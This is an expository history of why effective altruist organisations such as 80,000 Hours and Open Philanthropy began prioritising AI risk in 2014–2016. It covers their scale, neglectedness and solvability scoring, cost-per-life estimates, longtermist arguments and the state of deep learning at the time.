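# The early effective altruist case for working on AI risk, 2014–2016, and how far it rested on forecasts of computing power

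## Who was deciding what to work on, and what was AI like then?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Much of its early work concerned global health, particularly which charities prevent the most illness and death in poor countries for a given donation. Between 2014 and 2016, several organisations in the movement began to steer careers and grants towards reducing the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any then in existence would cause a catastrophe.

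Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recalled this shift in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He remembers people relying at first on a "Ray Kurzweil style argument" that computing power keeps growing and will eventually be enough for human-level AI. (Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist who wrote the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.) Todd said interest grew around 2016, more because of recent results in AI research. Which of these explanations better describes the case people made depends largely on the date.

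### The organisations and the people they shared

Effective altruism formed as separate communities began to converge in the later 2000s, according to doc.surf's encyclopaedia article *Effective altruism*. Some members assessed charities, some pledged part of their income or chose careers for the good they could do, and others worried about AI and the long-run future.

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most effective ones, was at the centre of the community that assessed charities. Its branch GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, a separate grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

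80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a typical career, 2,000 a year for 40 years. It began with a talk that Todd and fellow students gave in Oxford in 2010 to about two dozen people. Around six of them later changed their plans completely. Its central advice was to work on problems that are big, neglected and potentially solvable. In 2011 it joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to effective charities, under an umbrella body called the Centre for Effective Altruism.

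Oxford was also home to the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024. Its staff worked at first mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could be very hard to control. An early manuscript circulated among the guests at the institute's first conference on AI, in January 2011.

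The institute and the effective altruists had close ties. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* notes that Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, was on the institute's senior staff. The institute's own profile on the listings site Idealist, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, mentions a shared office with the Centre for Effective Altruism and a joint venture, the Global Priorities Project. These ties make it easy to believe Todd's explanation that 80,000 Hours was aware of AI very early partly because its founders happened to meet Bostrom in Oxford. On that account, its interest in AI came first from philosophers working nearby, and only later from developments in AI laboratories.

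Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it changed its name in 2013, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. It first aimed to build a friendly AI that could improve itself, but over time its aim became to reduce the risk of an unfriendly one. From 2013 its staff worked mostly on mathematical research. Yudkowsky had also written for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that began at Bostrom's institute, and he used those posts to start the forum LessWrong in 2009.

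Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, helped set up the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2014. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the administrator of Bostrom's institute.

GiveWell came to the subject because many of its readers were interested in MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the contacts that followed: talks with Singularity Institute staff and with Tallinn in 2011, a post about the institute by Holden Karnofsky in 2012, and meetings between Karnofsky and MIRI in 2013 and 2014. Karnofsky later became Open Philanthropy's executive director. Two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, joined him at the 2013 meeting. By 2015 Amodei was a researcher at the Silicon Valley laboratory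 of the Chinese company Baidu, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Amodei co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Daniel Dewey, whom Bostrom's institute had hired in 2012, moved to Open Philanthropy in 2015.

80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and the Oxford philosophers all concluded that AI risk deserved attention, but they had been reading the same book and talking to many of the same people, so their agreement carries less weight than independent conclusions would. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) acknowledges that the main technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah) were close friends from GiveWell and effective altruist circles, all fairly junior, and not a representative sample of researchers. Open Philanthropy also interviewed three senior computer scientists in 2014, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell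 and Tom Dietterich, and Karnofsky later discussed the main conclusions with a significant number of other researchers. Those later conversations were confidential and often short, though, and Karnofsky claimed only that they gave few signs that the view was clearly unreasonable.

### What deep learning could do by 2016

AI research in these years was mostly about deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on data. Each layer has simple units that combine the numbers they receive and pass a result to the next layer. Training uses many examples to adjust the strength of the connections between units until the network's output is close to the right answer. Nobody writes the rules by hand, so the same method can in principle train a network to label photographs, transcribe speech or choose moves in a game.

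The breakthrough came in image recognition. In the yearly ImageNet contest, a program makes five guesses at what a photograph shows, and it counts as an error if none is right. The best team in 2010, before deep learning, had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2012 a deep network beat the previous year's result by 9.4 percentage points, when the typical yearly improvement had been about three. By 2015 the best error rate was 3.6%, lower than a trained human's 5.1%. Speech recognition improved similarly. In 2011, on a standard set of recordings, the older statistical method got about 24% of the transcription wrong and deep networks got about 16% wrong. By 2015 the error rate was around 8%.

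Google announced in January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010. Karnofsky gives the price as $500 million. DeepMind's founders were already known to people who worried about AI. Demis Hassabis had spoken at the Oxford conference in January 2011, and Shane Legg had once won a prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. Google set up an AI ethics board at the time of the purchase.

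Deep learning also moved beyond recognising things to playing games. In 2015 a single system played many Atari video games at roughly human level without being tuned for each one. It learned by trial and error to estimate how much future score each possible action would bring. Go was harder because it has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used deep networks to pick out promising moves and evaluate positions as it searched ahead. In October 2015 it won eight of ten games against a professional. DeepMind published a paper on AlphaGo in January 2016, and in March an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, four games to one.

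Karnofsky, writing two months later, did not treat the Go result as decisive. It was debatable whether the result should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware had gone into it. Deep learning also did many things badly. Researchers had begun using it to translate phrases, describe pictures in a sentence and answer questions, but the results were seldom comparable to a human's. They had trouble combining it with logical reasoning. Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, was still an open problem that might prove very difficult.

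### The order of events

Timelines Wiki supplies most of the dates for the organisations:

| Date | AI research and companies | The organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep learning transforms the ImageNet contest | Karnofsky writes about the Singularity Institute |
| January 2014 | Google announces its purchase of DeepMind | |
| Spring 2014 | | The Future of Life Institute starts |
| July–September 2014 | | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
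| October 2014 | | 80,000 Hours asks readers of the book to get in touch |
| 2–5 January 2015 | | The Future of Life Institute holds its Puerto Rico conference |
| August 2015 | | Open Philanthropy publishes its first write-up on AI risk |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats a professional | |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce the new laboratory | |
| January 2016 | DeepMind publishes the AlphaGo paper | |
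| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| 7 April 2016 | | 80,000 Hours releases a profile of AI risk as a problem |
| 6 May 2016 | | Open Philanthropy announces that AI risk will be a major priority |

The Puerto Rico conference brought together many of the people worried about AI and many of those building it. Tallinn helped pay for it (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). No journalists attended, and guests needed permission to share one another's remarks (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Elon Musk and all three founders of DeepMind were there, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. The meeting produced a list of research priorities, and leading researchers signed an open letter calling for AI that is robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation when it learned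 of the conference, sent people to it, and resumed the investigation afterwards. Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference the turning point at which top academics began to focus on the risk.

The ideas behind the case for working on AI risk came before deep learning, as speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. MIRI was twelve years old when deep learning won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and Bostrom's institute had already turned to AI the year before. But every decision in the right-hand column from 2014 onwards came after that breakthrough, and the two biggest commitments, in April and May 2016, came within weeks of the Lee Sedol match. The case still predated language models and most of AI's commercial success. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text-generating model, in 2019 and released ChatGPT in late 2022. Todd concedes that 80,000 Hours did not foresee how good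 such models would become.

The documents of 2014 and 2016 both came after a breakthrough, but they differ in how far they depend on it. 80,000 Hours' appeal of October 2014, *Want to do something about the risks of artificial intelligence?*, is a few short paragraphs long and mentions no technical results. It cites the book's good reviews, Musk's support, and the growth of the organisations working on the problem. Karnofsky's post of May 2016 goes through deep learning's record in detail.

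Todd slightly conflates the two moments in memory. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026, Todd dates the organisation's "mini call to action" to 2015 or 2016 and credits it to the founding of OpenAI, the recent release of *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. The last of these happened in March 2016, seventeen months after the October 2014 appeal.

### Three names for advanced AI

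No AI system in 2016 could do an ordinary person's job or threaten anyone's survival. The argument was about future machines, and the people making it used different names for different levels of ability.

*Human-level AI* can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Surveys of the period used the term "high-level machine intelligence". An AI could meet this standard without matching the best workers or being able to do every job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a similar but stricter term for a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

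Bostrom uses *superintelligence* to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all areas. A machine that could replace the average accountant, nurse and programmer would count as human-level AI but fall well short of superintelligence.

Open Philanthropy's term, *transformative AI*, is defined by AI's effect on the world. Karnofsky's rough definition is AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version includes AI systems able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off such a change. It also includes systems able to do, at similar cost to human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons also qualifies if it is itself the main cause of such a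 change.

Almost any human-level AI or superintelligence would probably be transformative, but AI could be transformative without being either. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It could speed up science enormously while being useless at most other work.

The choice of term affects what a forecast can show. Transformative AI is mostly the easier standard to meet, so it could well arrive before human-level AI, in which case a date forecast for human-level AI would be too late for transformative AI. Kurzweil's style of argument also depends on comparing computers with the human brain, and such comparisons bear more directly on human-level AI. Karnofsky thought there were many possible paths to transformative AI, and that some did not require machines to reproduce most of what a brain does.

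## How did the test of big, neglected and solvable work?

Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours both had to compare AI risk with very different problems, such as malaria and factory farming. Economists can often use trials to work out how many years of healthy life a given sum buys when spent on a medical treatment, but no trial could measure the benefit of research on machines that did not exist yet. So both organisations asked three broader questions about each cause: how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, how many resources already went to it, and how much progress extra resources would bring.

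Open Philanthropy called the three criteria importance, neglectedness and tractability, while 80,000 Hours called them scale, neglectedness and solvability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits Open Philanthropy with creating the test, which 80,000 Hours then developed with staff at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

### From ratings to a formula

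At first the answers were rough ratings. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* scored each cause from 1 to 5 on each question. AI had no entry of its own and came under global catastrophic risks, which got 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for "uncrowdedness". Global health got 2, 5 and 3, and ending factory farming got 2, 4 and 4. The tractability score for catastrophic risks was low because nobody knew which projects would reduce them, and some might backfire. For example, research on the dangers of synthetic biology could help someone discover a dangerous use of it.

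80,000 Hours gave its top marks to research on priorities and to promoting effective altruism. It did both itself, and admitted that it might be biased. It also warned that the marks did not correspond to any scale. A 4 was better than a 2, but not necessarily twice as good, so adding or multiplying the marks had no clear meaning.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, supplied the missing mathematics. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a formula for the value of research that resembled the three-factor model and gave tractability a mathematical meaning. In a talk two years later, *Prospecting for gold* (2016), Cotton-Barratt presented a simpler version. It starts from what a donor wants to know, the good that one extra dollar does, and splits this into three ratios:

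**good done per extra dollar** = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is scale, the second is solvability and the third is neglectedness. "Share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. The equation is therefore true by definition. It is useful because people can estimate the three parts more easily than the whole.

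Suppose that solving a problem completely would save a million lives, that the world spends $10 million on it, and that doubling the spending would solve a tenth of the problem. The extra $10 million would then save 100,000 lives, at $100 each.

The third ratio, neglectedness, depends only on how much money a problem already gets. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase for a problem that gets $10 million, but only a 0.1% increase for one that gets $100 million. This alone doesn't prove that neglected problems are better, because the second ratio, solvability, can change with funding too. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' announcement of the new definitions gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. If progress is proportional to spending, doubling the money achieves 1% of the goal when $10 million is committed and 10% when $100 million is committed. Solvability is then ten times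 higher at the higher level of funding, and neglectedness is ten times lower. Another commenter correctly replied that these changes offset each other. A dollar therefore does as much good at either level, and neglect is no advantage in such a case.

Neglect is an advantage when returns diminish, meaning that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Cotton-Barratt argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) that in a field made up of many dissimilar problems, such as research or lobbying, progress should grow with the logarithm of the resources spent. Each doubling then solves about the same share of the problem, so solvability stays constant and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. Going from $10 million to $20 million brings as much progress as going from $100 million to $200 million, at a tenth of the cost. Cotton-Barratt's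 evidence included drug approvals and the history of research.

The usual explanation is that people take the best opportunities first. In the 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt gave the example of mass vaccination, which had been one of the best uses of a donation until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it. Similarly, the first book on superintelligence matters much more than the 101st.

### What a point meant

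80,000 Hours turned the three ratios into points. The main values in its rubric, in the form it took after several revisions, are these:

| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk if the problem were solved | Neglectedness: annual spending on the problem | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | |
| 14 | 1% | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million | |
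| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Two extra points always mean ten times better, so one point means about 3.2 times better. The scale is logarithmic, like the Richter scale for earthquakes. 80,000 Hours chose it because causes differ too much to fit easily on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on ending factory farming, a difference of more than a thousand times. On a logarithmic scale, adding a cause's three scores is also equivalent to multiplying the three ratios. Someone choosing a career could add up to four more points for how well the work suited them.

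Scale was hard to measure because causes do different kinds of good. In *Yardsticks* (2014), 80,000 Hours had already proposed using "yardsticks", measurable things that should go along with doing good. The rubric uses several yardsticks, with exchange rates between them. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point scores 14 points, the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year.

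That exchange rate is a value judgement, and it favours causes like AI. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 74 million expected lives if only the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016 count. (Expected lives are lives multiplied by the probability of saving them.) Even at 50 healthy years per life, that is a one-time gain of 3.7 billion healthy years. Saving a billion healthy years annually would exceed that within four years. The two are equal only if people not yet born count for a great deal, as 80,000 Hours thought they should.

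Solvability was the last of the three criteria to get a numerical definition. Until February 2017, 80,000 Hours scored it by qualitative judgement. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) then redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. 80,000 Hours thought doubling might remove 10–100% of the damage where progress was easy, and perhaps 1% where it was slow. The new definition let the terms cancel properly when the three criteria were multiplied, but 80,000 Hours conceded that the scores were still difficult to assign.

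The same revision counted only money and work intended to solve the problem when assessing neglectedness. For AI, this leaves out engineers who make a product more reliable for commercial reasons, even if their methods later help with safety. 80,000 Hours argued that solvability would correct for the omission, because doubling the deliberate effort will achieve less if others are already making much of the progress by accident.

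### How AI scored

80,000 Hours released its first profile of AI risk in April 2016. The announcement put funding at "well under $10 million a year" and gave no scores. AI was already top of 80,000 Hours' list that year. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI's score made it over a thousand times more promising than health in poor countries, which ranked last of ten causes.

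The individual scores come from a slightly later version of the profile, by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which the website American Security Today reposted. It must date from about 2017, because it mentions AlphaGo's run of 60 straight wins and treats that year's spending as still to come. The scores and the guesses behind them were:

- **Scale, 15 out of 16.** Wiblin put the chance that machine intelligence would cause a serious catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%.
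- **Neglectedness, 8 out of 12.** Annual funding was about $10 million.
- **Solvability, 4 out of 8.** Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%.

All three match the rubric. A 1% risk is worth 14 points and a 10% risk 16, so 15 points corresponds to a risk of about 3%. But the rubric's scale is for extinction, and Wiblin's estimate was for "a serious catastrophe", which could kill a tenth of humanity without coming close to extinction. A score of 15 is too high if many of the possible catastrophes were of that kind.

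The total is 27. By 80,000 Hours' conversion, this means one extra person working on the problem would cut existential risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, or one chance in 300,000.

The next table compares AI's published scores with approximate scores for two other causes, calculated by applying the rubric to 80,000 Hours' estimates. The health figures come from Wiblin's *Health in poor countries problem profile* (2016), which 80,000 Hours has since edited. The profile measures the damage in DALYs, or years of healthy life lost. The factory farming figures come from a later reply to OmariZi, a forum user who had asked how the ranking worked.

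| | AI risk | Health in poor countries | Factory farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 (1–10% risk of serious catastrophe) | about 13 (200–500 million DALYs a year) | 10–12 (0.01–0.1% of the future's expected value) |
| Neglectedness | 8 ($10 million a year) | 0 ($300 billion a year) | 6–8 ($10–100 million a year) |
| Solvability | 4 (1% from doubling) | at most 8 ("highly tractable") | about 4 ("moderately tractable") |
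| Total | 27 | at most 21 | 20–24 |

AI scores at least six points higher than health, or a thousand times, which agrees with the 2016 ranking. It leads by only about two points, or ten times, on scale, even though the rubric gives so much weight to extinction. It leads by eight points, or ten thousand times, on neglectedness, and trails by up to four points on solvability. On these numbers, AI came out ahead of health mainly because so few people were working on it. Its main advantage over factory farming, which was also neglected, was scale.

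80,000 Hours did not take such gaps literally. It was reasonably confident in a difference of four points or more and treated a difference of three or fewer as a close call. It doubted that any problem was really ten thousand times better to work on than another, partly because a very high score could be a mistake and partly because work on an apparently minor problem can turn out to be useful.

People could also use the same test and reach a different ranking. Anders Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's institute, used the same three criteria in *Best problems to work on?*. He ranked AI third among existential risks for humanity as a whole, after nuclear war and biotechnology, but thought it might come first for a research group like the institute.

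### What the guesses imply for the cost of saving a life

These scores imply a cost per life saved. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, near the middle of Wiblin's range, another $10 million would double the effort and remove 1% of the risk, lowering it from 5% to 4.95%. If the catastrophe would kill all 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, this would save 3.7 million expected lives, at about $2.70 each.

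By comparison, the early list of causes put the cost of saving a life with bed nets against malaria at several thousand dollars. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, its current guide, gives $3,000 as the cost of saving a child's life through the charities GiveWell has identified. At $2.70, work on AI would be about 1,100 times cheaper, without counting any future generations. Each guess changes the answer in direct proportion:

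| Change to the calculation | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|
| None (5% risk, 1% cut, $10 million) | $2.70 |
| The risk is 10% | $1.35 |
| The risk is 1% | $13.50 |
| Doubling cuts the risk by 10% | $0.27 |
| Doubling cuts the risk by 0.1% | $27 |
| The catastrophe kills one person in ten | $27 |
| The doubling has to last ten years | $27 |
| All four pessimistic changes together | $13,500 |

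The $10 million was a yearly figure, and the profile did not specify how long the doubling had to last to achieve the 1% cut. The calculation assumes that one year is enough. If the doubling had to last the whole century, the cost would be $270 per life, still much less than $3,000.

No single change in the table makes AI more expensive per life than bed nets, but the four pessimistic ones, none of them absurd, together make it more than four times as expensive. By the time of the reply to OmariZi, 80,000 Hours put the risk at about 10% and annual funding at around $100 million, and still expected doubling the funding to cut the risk by 1%. That gives $13.50 per life for the same population. The cost per life was higher than before, despite the higher risk estimate, because AI was less neglected.

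### Objections to the test

Critics' first complaint was that the inputs were guesses. Sadoff, then a Harvard student, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* that 80,000 Hours gave no source or explanation for its figure of up to 10%. The survey of researchers that Wiblin quoted was about when human-level AI would arrive, not whether it would cause a catastrophe. Wiblin answered doubters that nobody needs to be certain of a fire to buy fire insurance. That is true, but insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and nobody had such a record for AI.

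Multiplying guesses makes this worse. If each of the three guesses could be ten times too high, their product could be a thousand times too high, an error about as large as AI's whole lead over health. If the errors were independent, they would usually cancel in part, and three typical tenfold errors would combine into an error of about 50 times. But the errors may well have been related, since someone convinced by *Superintelligence* might easily guess high on both the danger and the value of research. The cause at the top of a list is also more likely to have had errors in its favour.

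80,000 Hours accepted much of this. It advised readers to take the totals with "a lot of salt" and considered other evidence before recommending a cause. It argued that causes differ so much that even inaccurate estimates can beat intuition, and that writing the guesses down lets other people challenge them. This is a good defence of the method, and it supports putting AI on a list of promising causes, but it doesn't support the claim that AI was a thousand times better than health.

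Sadoff's other complaint, that a 1% cut is negligible, is much weaker. Whether a cut is worthwhile depends on its cost and the size of the risk, and removing 1% of a 5% chance of extinction for $10 million would be a bargain.

Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is too hard. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think this is very difficult. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a perpetual motion machine, which would be wonderful, but almost nobody is working on one because it is impossible. The test deals with this by scoring solvability separately. 80,000 Hours added that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it. It thought this was true of the neglect of future generations, because most people and institutions give their interests too little weight.

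In practice, AI's scores for neglectedness and solvability are hard to keep apart. Decades of spending on malaria show what more spending would achieve, but a field with $10 million a year and fewer than 100 people has almost no such record. AI earned eight points for being so neglected, and for the same reason it lacked the best evidence for a solvability score, so the 1% was largely a judgement call. Wiblin wrote that someone could choose to work on something else because the problem might be very hard.

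The assumption of diminishing returns can also be questioned. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. Some problems yield little benefit until the whole solution is in place, just as a bridge is of little use until it crosses the river. Controlling a superintelligent machine might be like this, if one remaining flaw were enough for disaster. 80,000 Hours partly met this objection by scoring a 10% chance of solving all of a problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it, so research that made a complete solution slightly more likely would still count. But that does not show that the first researchers raise the chance by more than later ones do. 80,000 Hours itself allowed that returns might increase when an area is very small, as AI safety was in 2016, though it was unsure of this.

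A cause's score is also an average, but donors fund particular programs. Bed nets are far more effective than most health spending, so "malaria" scores better than "global health", and someone could make almost any problem look better by defining it narrowly. The comparison in the table has this flaw, because research on AI safety is a narrow field, while health in poor countries includes every hospital and clinic. Comparing AI with bed nets, as in the cost calculation, is fairer to health.

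Supporters of the test mostly agreed. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* quotes a description of it as a heuristic that can miss outstanding projects in low-ranked causes and does not rule out bad ones in high-ranked causes. Choosing between projects was a separate second step. Cotton-Barratt multiplied the value of the area by the quality of the project and the quality of the team, so a weak team could cancel out the advantage of a good cause. In global health, where researchers had enough data to compare projects, the best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. AI safety had no comparable data, so a donor in 2016 who accepted all of 80,000 Hours' scores still had little evidence about which AI project to fund.

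## Why was AI judged so big a problem?

AI scored high on scale partly because 80,000 Hours gave great weight to people who might live in the future. Philosophers had worked out the reasons for doing so by 2013, and these did not depend on results in AI research.

### The argument from future generations

In steps, the argument is:

1. People who live in the future matter as much as people alive now.
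2. There could be a huge number of them.
3. Human extinction would prevent all of their lives, and some lesser disasters could permanently ruin them.
4. Advanced AI could cause extinction, or people could lose control of it for good.
5. So even if the probability of such a disaster is modest, reducing it has great expected value. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed.)

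Only step 4 is about AI. The first three apply equally to nuclear war or an engineered plague, and the best-known illustration of step 3 is about nuclear war. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes it from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. With the population of 2016, the second war would kill only 74 million more people than the first, but it would also prevent every later generation, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

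Bostrom gives several estimates of how many lives that could be. Counting a life as 100 years, they are:

| Assumption | Possible future lives |
|---|---|
| A billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ (1 followed by 16 zeros) |
| Biological humans settle the reachable universe | 10³² |
| Most future minds run on computers | 10⁵² |

Even the lowest estimate of future lives is more than a million times the population of 2016. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom concluded that people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

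Computing power enters this argument only in the highest estimate. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom divided the computing power that a star's energy could support, 10⁴² operations per second, by that of a human brain, which he put at 10¹⁷ or less, citing Kurzweil among his sources. But he also made an estimate for biological humans, which needs no such comparison, and remarked that the exact numbers did not matter so long as they were huge.

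In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also argues that such large numbers are a reason for caution rather than for developing technology as fast as possible. If humanity could fill the nearby galaxies with people, every second of delay would lose at least ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or delay progress by decades at most, so whether humanity ever gets there matters far more than when. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone could therefore expect wonderful things from AI and still think that making it safe was much more important than getting it soon.

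Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), defended a similar conclusion more cautiously. Beckstead was well placed to bring it to the people making decisions. By July 2013 he was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, and he had worked for both Giving What We Can and GiveWell (Muehlhauser 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*).

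Beckstead gave humanity and its descendants at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years, because a lower figure would require more certainty about the future than anyone has. If they survived that long, he gave them at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting 100 trillion years. One per cent of one per cent of 100 trillion years is 10 billion years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would gain 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Beckstead compared this with making the present century go twice as well, which is worth one extra century, or a hundredth as much.

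The calculation needs four assumptions about value:

- **Period Independence.** How much one period of history adds to the value of the whole does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- **Additionality.** A period in which people live good lives makes history better than if that period had never happened.
- **Temporal Impartiality.** It makes no difference when a benefit or harm occurs.
- **Risk Neutrality.** An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

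Temporal Impartiality is easy to accept. If someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, the injury is just as bad in 110 years as in 10. An economist who discounted the future at 5% a year would have to call the earlier injury over a hundred times worse.

Additionality is much more controversial. Many people think that extinction would be terrible for those who die, but that people who never come to exist lose nothing. Beckstead devotes a chapter to arguing against such views, but anyone who still holds one can reject the whole calculation.

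The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that humanity's survival will become much safer. Bostrom reports that typical estimates of the total existential risk this century are 10–20%, and admits that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. If the risk stayed that high in every century, humanity could expect to last only another five to ten centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would gain five to ten years of civilisation instead of 100 million. Critics of this style of argument have since raised the same objection. Beckstead argued that the risk would fall once people lived on many planets, since a single disaster would be unlikely to kill them all. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether it will happen. If the risk doesn't fall, counting future generations still makes preventing extinction about 12 to 25 times as valuable, assuming each person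 alive would otherwise lose 40 years of life, which is a big difference but not an astronomical one.

Beckstead did not claim great confidence in the thesis. Curing a child's blindness might also help the distant future through everything the child goes on to do, and a small but lasting improvement in people's values might be easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe. So the argument was a reason to look for ways to influence the long-run future, but not by itself a reason to focus on AI.

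The case was also several years old when effective altruists acted on it. In a later interview with Beckstead, excerpted by Giving Compass, Wiblin said there had been few new arguments since 2012. Beckstead mostly agreed, and regretted not having acted sooner, though doing so had seemed "pretty crazy" at the time. Beckstead thought the main change was that progress in AI had made the subject more tangible.

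### The case from people already alive

Bostrom had also considered the case where only existing people count. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He put this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and called it very important but not completely dominating. Where a donor should give would depend on detailed calculations of which problem that donor could best help with.

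By 80,000 Hours' guesses, work on AI risk was about a thousand times as effective as distributing bed nets, even without counting future generations, but it was less effective once all four pessimistic changes were made together. The argument therefore depended most on future generations for people who found the pessimistic numbers more believable.

Leaving out future generations also weakens the case for caution. Bostrom pointed out that people alive now might benefit enormously from advanced technology, perhaps by living much longer, but only if it arrives before they die. Someone who cares only about people alive now has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the deaths that delay would cause.

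Another argument was historical. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recalls asking what the next change on the scale of the industrial revolution might be. Wealth, population and technology had changed very slowly for thousands of years before they began to accelerate around 1800. In 2016, 80,000 Hours decided that AI was the most likely cause of another such acceleration.

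Karnofsky made the same comparison when Open Philanthropy announced its new priority that May. He could think of no other development that was as likely to transform the world on a similar time frame and had such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes. He put the chance that no such AI would arrive within 20 years at up to 90%, but thought the stakes more than made up for this.

This argument is easier to accept than the one about 10⁵² lives, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that a huge change is important to influence if anyone can influence it. The industrial revolution made most people's lives better in the long run, and Karnofsky expected AI to be good on the whole too. Even someone in 1750 who foresaw factories and railways, and knew how much was at stake, might have had no idea what to do.

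Some effective altruists cared most about preventing suffering. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) offered them an argument that extinction might not be the worst outcome. A superintelligent machine with the wrong goals could spread through space and create vast numbers of minds to work for it, some of which might suffer. This possibility is very speculative, but it gives even people who reject Additionality a reason to care about the distant future, because they can think it bad to create miserable lives without thinking it good to create happy ones.

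### Misuse, accidents and economic disruption

The announcement divided the dangers into three groups. One was "misuse", in which a government, terrorists or anyone else seeking power could use AI to develop an enormously powerful technology. Karnofsky thought the possible damage was nearly limitless and might be permanent, but he did not want such scenarios to dominate thinking about AI any more than they would for another powerful technology.

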